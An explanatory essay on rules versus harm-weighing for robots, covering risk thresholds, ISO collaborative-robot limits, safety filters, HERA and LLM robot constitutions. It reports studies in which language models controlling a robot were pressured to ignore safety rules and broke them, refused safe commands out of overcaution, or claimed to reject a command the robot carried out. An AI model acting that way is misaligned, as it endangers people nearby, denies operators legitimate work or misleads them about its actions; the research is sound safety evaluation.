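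A car may drive faster because its utility function gives more weight to time, because it estimates a lower risk, or because it learned from people who drive fast. The behaviour alone doesn't show which of these is the cause, or whether the car calculates a utility at all, so we can't infer from it that Tesla's software gives other people's safety a low weight.

Delivery robots have caused a similar dispute on pavements. In late 2025, Block Club Chicago reported on a residents' petition to pause the city's trial of the robots over concerns about pedestrian safety and accessibility. Customers get their meals and the companies get paid, but a robot on a narrow pavement can obstruct a wheelchair user who gains nothing from the delivery.

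She can't correct the robot's utility function by demonstrating a better route, and the company has no commercial reason to ask her for one. The petition went to the city, which can decide where the robots may operate without knowing how they weigh her convenience against delivering a meal late.

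## Should some harms be forbidden instead of weighed?

A city can ban robots from a narrow pavement no matter how much their deliveries are worth. Similarly, a designer can forbid a robot from taking any action that would cause certain harms, instead of lowering the action's score.

Suppose a delivery is worth +10 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone, while staying at the depot is worth 0 and injures nobody. A designer can deal with the risk in at least four ways:

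- *A large penalty* makes the injury one more term in the sum. If an injury is worth −50,000, the delivery has an expected utility of 10 − 5 = +5, so the robot goes. At −200,000, it has 10 − 20 = −10, so the robot stays.
- *A strict priority* compares the chances of injury first and considers everything else only if they are equal. The depot is safer, so the robot stays.
- *A limit on probability* excludes every option whose chance of injury is above a set level, such as 1 in 8,000. The robot then picks the best of the rest, so it goes.
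- *An absolute prohibition* excludes every act of a certain kind. If it covers anything that might injure someone, it is a zero-risk rule and forbids nearly all movement.

The differences are clearer with two more deliveries, one of urgent medicine and one on a very safe route:

| Rule | Parcel: +10, risk 1 in 10,000 | Medicine: +1,000, risk 1 in 5,000 | Safe route: +10, risk 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
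| Penalty of −50,000 | Go (+5) | Go (+990) | Go (+9.95) |
| Penalty of −200,000 | Stay (−10) | Go (+960) | Go (+9.8) |
| Strict priority | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Limit of 1 in 8,000 | Go | Stay | Go |
| Zero risk | Stay | Stay | Stay |

Unlike a penalty, the limit can't be outweighed by a large enough benefit. Strict priority and the zero-risk rule differ only when every option is risky. If someone could trip over the robot even when it is parked, the robot takes the least dangerous option under strict priority but has no permitted option under the zero-risk rule. Strict priority would also make the robot take a three-hour detour to cut the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,001.

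With only a limit, the robot has no reason to be safer than the limit requires. It would accept a risk of 1 in 8,100 instead of 1 in 1,000,000 to arrive one second earlier. A designer can fix this by keeping a penalty as well, so that the limit excludes some options and the penalty helps rank the rest.

### Small risks add up

Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that risk causes trouble for any view on which one consideration always overrides another. If a rule forbids any act that might produce a certain harm, it forbids almost every act. If it forbids only acts that are sure to produce the harm, it almost never applies. And if it forbids acts whose probability of producing the harm is above some threshold, it can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both.

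The last problem arises with two parcel deliveries that each have a 1 in 10,000 risk of injury. Each is within the limit of 1 in 8,000, but together they have a risk of about 1 in 5,000. A robot that checks one trip at a time will make both deliveries, but if it checks its plan for the whole day, it will make only one. Over 10,000 such deliveries, the chance of at least one injury is about 63%. Huemer's own example is a criminal court, which will eventually punish an innocent person if it requires anything less than certainty of guilt.

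Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2019), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people, so risks to different people shouldn't be added together. On this view, 10,000 deliveries past 10,000 different people are acceptable if a risk of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for each person. The argument helps a city fleet more than a household robot. A robot that exposes the same resident to that risk once a day for ten years has about a 31% chance of injuring her, so the limit has to cover her total exposure, not just one trip.

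*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) discusses another proposal, which is to ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. But a designer can divide almost any dangerous job into steps whose individual risks are small enough to ignore. A limit on risk therefore means little until somebody decides which people and what period it covers.

### Limits on speed, distance and force

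A robot has no sensor for a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury, so safety engineers mostly limit things that it can measure. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second part of the international standard ISO 10218, sets requirements for workplaces that use industrial robots. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, explains that this part now includes the rules for collaborative robots, which work close to people. They used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. There are three types of collaboration:

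- *Hand-guided control*: a person leads the robot by hand.
- *Speed and separation monitoring*: the robot slows down or stops to keep a minimum distance from people.
- *Power and force limiting*: the robot may touch people, but not hard enough to injure them.

The minimum distance depends on how fast the robot and the person move. Suppose a robot travels at 1 metre per second and takes half a second to stop, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The gap can shrink by up to (1 + 1.6) × 0.5 = 1.3 metres before the robot stops, so it has to start braking when the person is more than 1.3 metres away. If the robot slows to 0.2 metres per second and still takes half a second to stop, the gap can shrink by up to 0.9 metres.

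The value of the robot's work doesn't enter this calculation, but people weighed risks when they set up the safeguards. According to *More safety for humans and machines*, by the sensor manufacturer SICK, the standard used to require much the same reliability from most safety functions. The required reliability now depends on how severe an injury could be, how exposed people are, how probable the event is and whether they could avoid harm. The aim is to make risk as low as "reasonably practicable", which depends partly on what further safety would cost.

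The standard doesn't apply to medical uses or healthcare. The designer of a robot that helps an elderly resident out of bed can use the standard's methods, but still has to justify the limits for someone who may be frail.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A *safety filter* is software that checks each command before the robot carries it out. If the command would break a limit, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that wouldn't. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) gives the formula, which in simplified form is:

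u* = arg min ‖u − planned command‖², among commands u that meet the safety condition

The condition often uses a *control barrier function* h, a number that is positive when the robot is inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The robot may approach the edge, but more and more slowly:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The number γ sets how quickly the robot may approach. Suppose a robot has to stay at least 1 metre from a person who is standing still, so h is the distance minus 1. If γ is 0.5 per second, the robot may move towards her at no more than 0.5 × h. Its planner asks for 1 metre per second:

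| Distance | h | Highest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 | 1.5 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 4 metres the filter doesn't change the command. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends this to robots with several limits, and its filter also leaves a command unchanged if the command meets all of them. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a filter works however the original controller was designed. This is useful for trained policies, which are harder to change than planners.

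But a filter can keep people safe and still stop the robot from doing its job, as *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains. Suppose the person stands directly between the robot and the door, and the planner keeps commanding it to drive straight ahead. At 1 metre, the permitted command closest to the planner's is to stop, so the robot waits in front of her although it could go around. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies these unwanted resting points and cases where the robot repeats a loop. A planner that takes the limit into account from the start can look for a way around her.

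### Checking a plan against several principles

Limits on speed and force don't distinguish a robot that pushes someone out of its way from one that brushes against her by accident. Some researchers in *machine ethics*, the study of how to build moral principles into machines, have written software that can make this distinction. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) describes how one such program, the Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent (HERA), works. A person first writes a causal model that lists the possible actions, their consequences and the robot's goals. HERA stores each moral principle as a set of logical formulas and checks whether an action satisfies them.

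*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) defines three principles of this kind, and *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a fourth, which researchers implemented in a later version of HERA called Juno:

- *Deontology*: the plan contains no action that is bad in itself.
- *Utilitarianism*: the plan leads to one of the best states the robot can reach.
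- *Do no harm*: the plan doesn't cause any bad outcome.
- *Double effect*: the robot intends some benefit and no harm, doesn't use harm as a means to the benefit, and does more good than harm overall.

Suppose the robot can deliver its parcel either by using a noisy lift, which wakes a neighbour, or by pushing someone out of a doorway. Delivery is worth +10 and each harm is worth −2, so both plans total +8. The model also lists pushing people as bad in itself.

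| Principle | Wake the neighbour | Push the person | Stay at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Utilitarianism | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | Doesn't apply |

No plan satisfies every principle, so somebody has to choose which ones the robot must follow. Double effect seems the most sensible for this case, because it allows the robot to wake someone as a side effect but not to shove her aside. It still needs utilities, though, because it forbids plans that do more harm than good. If waking the neighbour had a utility of −12, double effect would forbid that plan too.

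Huemer discusses double effect as a way for an absolute prohibition to cope with risk. A pilot may not know whether a bomb will kill civilians, but he may know he doesn't intend it to. One objection is that people can't be certain of their own intentions. This is less of a problem for HERA because its model includes the intentions, but somebody has to write the model correctly.

HERA's dependence on such models is its main weakness. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that the robot can't revise its models when it learns something new or enters a new environment. The definitions of utilitarianism and "do no harm" also refer to a plan's final state, so they don't specify whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury counts as harm.

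### Written rules for robots run by large models

Large language models can follow rules in ordinary language, so a designer no longer has to turn every principle into logic. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues call a set of such rules a *constitution* and include it in the instructions to the model that runs the robot.

They generated many of their constitutions automatically. One model looked at photographs of homes and offices and suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table. Another model edited the picture. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. The tests asked a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to judge instructions like these, along with others based on hospital injury reports and moral dilemmas. The researchers compared its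 answers with people's judgments:

| Rules | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to swap good and bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, revised ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's main result is the 84.3%, but most of the improvement comes from the test in which the model was told to treat good as bad. Under normal instructions, the best set of rules on average improved agreement by only about 4 percentage points. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question. The results are therefore better evidence that the rules protect against a corrupted model than that they improve everyday judgement. The rules also run to about 300,000 characters, which few owners would read.

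The researchers revised rules by having a model generate cases where a rule gives a bad result and then amend the rule. Asimov's first law forbids injuring a human being, so a robot that follows it strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended version requires the robot to minimize harm. This allows the surgery, but the robot must again weigh harms instead of following a prohibition. The model also made simpler mistakes, such as refusing to let someone cut a banana in a live demonstration because it classified the banana as fragile.

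Judging an instruction is easier than obeying a rule for an hour while someone argues with you. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, tested this with four language models that gave commands to a humanoid robot. The models received five rules based on the ISO standard:

1. Stop if the camera is disconnected.
2. Move at no more than 30% speed if a person is within 1 metre.
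3. Don't move at all if a person is within half a metre.
4. Sit down if the battery is below 15%.
5. Stay inside the workspace.

The rules overrode any order from the operator. Each of the 40 sessions had 100 scripted commands with simulated sensor readings, and some commands told the model to ignore a rule. In half the sessions the model saw the whole conversation, and in the other half it saw recent messages and a summary. These are the total violations in five sessions:

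| Model | Whole conversation | Recent messages and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
| qwen3:8b | 156 | 51 |

The models also refused safe commands. In each session, the right response was to move at 30% speed on 17 occasions. When given the whole conversation, Gemini did this fewer than two times on average and refused to move the other times. In a follow-up simulation, a larger Qwen model broke no rules but refused 62% of commands. *LEASH* (2026) also found that some models become too cautious when people are present. Counting only violations would give an excellent score to a robot that refuses to work.

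In another failure, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it had rejected a command while the robot carried it out at the full requested speed. In an early run, Gemini called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its answer, so the robot became unresponsive.

These were small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may well break fewer rules. Response time is a harder problem, because the three commercial models typically took 4 to 6 seconds to respond, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 4 to 6 metres in that time. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that ordinary software with fixed rules should enforce limits on speed and distance, and that language models should handle only decisions that can wait.

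A model also has to recognize when a rule applies. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, gave models 164 pictures with a stated physical limit, such as a maximum weight for each robot arm, and asked them to point to objects the robot could handle. The models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. More reasoning before answering and further training on just 200 examples both helped. Parada (July 2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, wrote that Google DeepMind's newest robot model was its safest yet at following such limits and at stopping when someone comes too close. This is the developer's own claim, and the announcement gives no figures.

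Translating written rules into ordinary software can make them more reliable. *LabGuard* (2026) turns a laboratory robot's rule against mixing something with sodium hypochlorite into an automatic check that runs while the robot works. People can still read the original rule, and the robot doesn't depend on a language model to apply it. But this works best when sensors can detect what the rule is about. A rule against handing someone a tool blade-first, an example from Bajrami and colleagues, is hard to reduce to a number.

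### Conflicts, dead ends and faulty sensors

A robot with more than one rule may be unable to obey them all. Sermanet and colleagues recall an Asimov story in which a robot has orders to fetch fuel from a dangerous pool and a rule to protect itself. It can't resolve the conflict, so it runs in circles around the pool. Bajrami and colleagues avoid this by ranking their rules. If someone is within half a metre when the battery runs low, the rule against moving takes priority over the rule to sit down.

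An order of priority doesn't help if the robot can't satisfy even one rule. Suppose the person in the filter example starts walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second when she is 2 metres away. To meet the condition, the robot has to back away at 0.5 metres per second. If there is a wall behind it, no available command meets the condition. Stopping is usually a sensible fallback, but not for a robot that is holding someone up. The designer has to decide in advance which violation is least bad, and weighing harms is an obvious way to do that.

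Limits also depend on how accurate the robot's information is. In Bajrami and colleagues' simulation, distance readings could be off by 0.1 metres. Of the commercial models' 61 violations, 3 happened when the reading complied with the rule but the true distance didn't. Errors in predicted risk can be much larger. If the parcel delivery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone but the robot estimates 1 in 10,000, it will make the delivery under either the penalty of −50,000 or the limit of 1 in 8,000.

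A speed limit is more robust than weighing harms because the robot only has to measure its own speed, not predict whether a child will run out from behind a parked car. This is a good practical reason to use fixed limits, even for a designer who thinks everything should, in principle, be weighed.

### Does a limit hide a trade-off?

A defender of utilities can argue that whoever sets a limit is weighing harms without admitting it. The limit of 1 in 8,000 allows the parcel delivery, which makes sense only if an injury is no worse than −100,000 (10 ÷ 1/10,000). But it forbids the medicine delivery, which makes sense only if an injury is at least as bad as −5,000,000 (1,000 ÷ 1/5,000). No single value for an injury fits both decisions, so on this view the limit is an inconsistent trade-off that leaves someone without medicine.

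A defender of limits can reply that the number is meant to set how much risk anyone may impose on a passer-by who gets nothing in return, not to measure how bad an injury is. Suppose each parcel delivery is worth 10 and an injury carries a penalty of −50,000. If 10,000 deliveries cause one injury on average, their expected total is +50,000. But no customer gains more than 10, while the injured person loses 50,000. More deliveries raise the total without giving her a better reason to accept the injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* acknowledges that maximizing expected utility may struggle to accommodate absolute moral constraints.

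This reply is convincing for parcels but less so for medicine. The patient is also one person, and she may die without the medicine. Her need seems more important than a 1 in 5,000 chance of injuring a passer-by, and a limit that ignores her need is hard to defend to her. A designer could set a higher limit for emergencies, as many countries let ambulances break some traffic rules. That is also a trade-off, but the public can see and dispute it before the robot is on the road.

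An absolute prohibition is much easier to justify for deliberate harm than for risk. A delivery robot can't work without exposing people to some risk, but it hardly ever needs to hurt someone to deliver a parcel, so a ban on deliberate harm would rarely interfere with its deliveries. The same ban would stop the robot nanny from pushing the child into the lake, which a responsibility term in its utility might not. A surgical robot would need an exception for cuts that the patient has agreed to.
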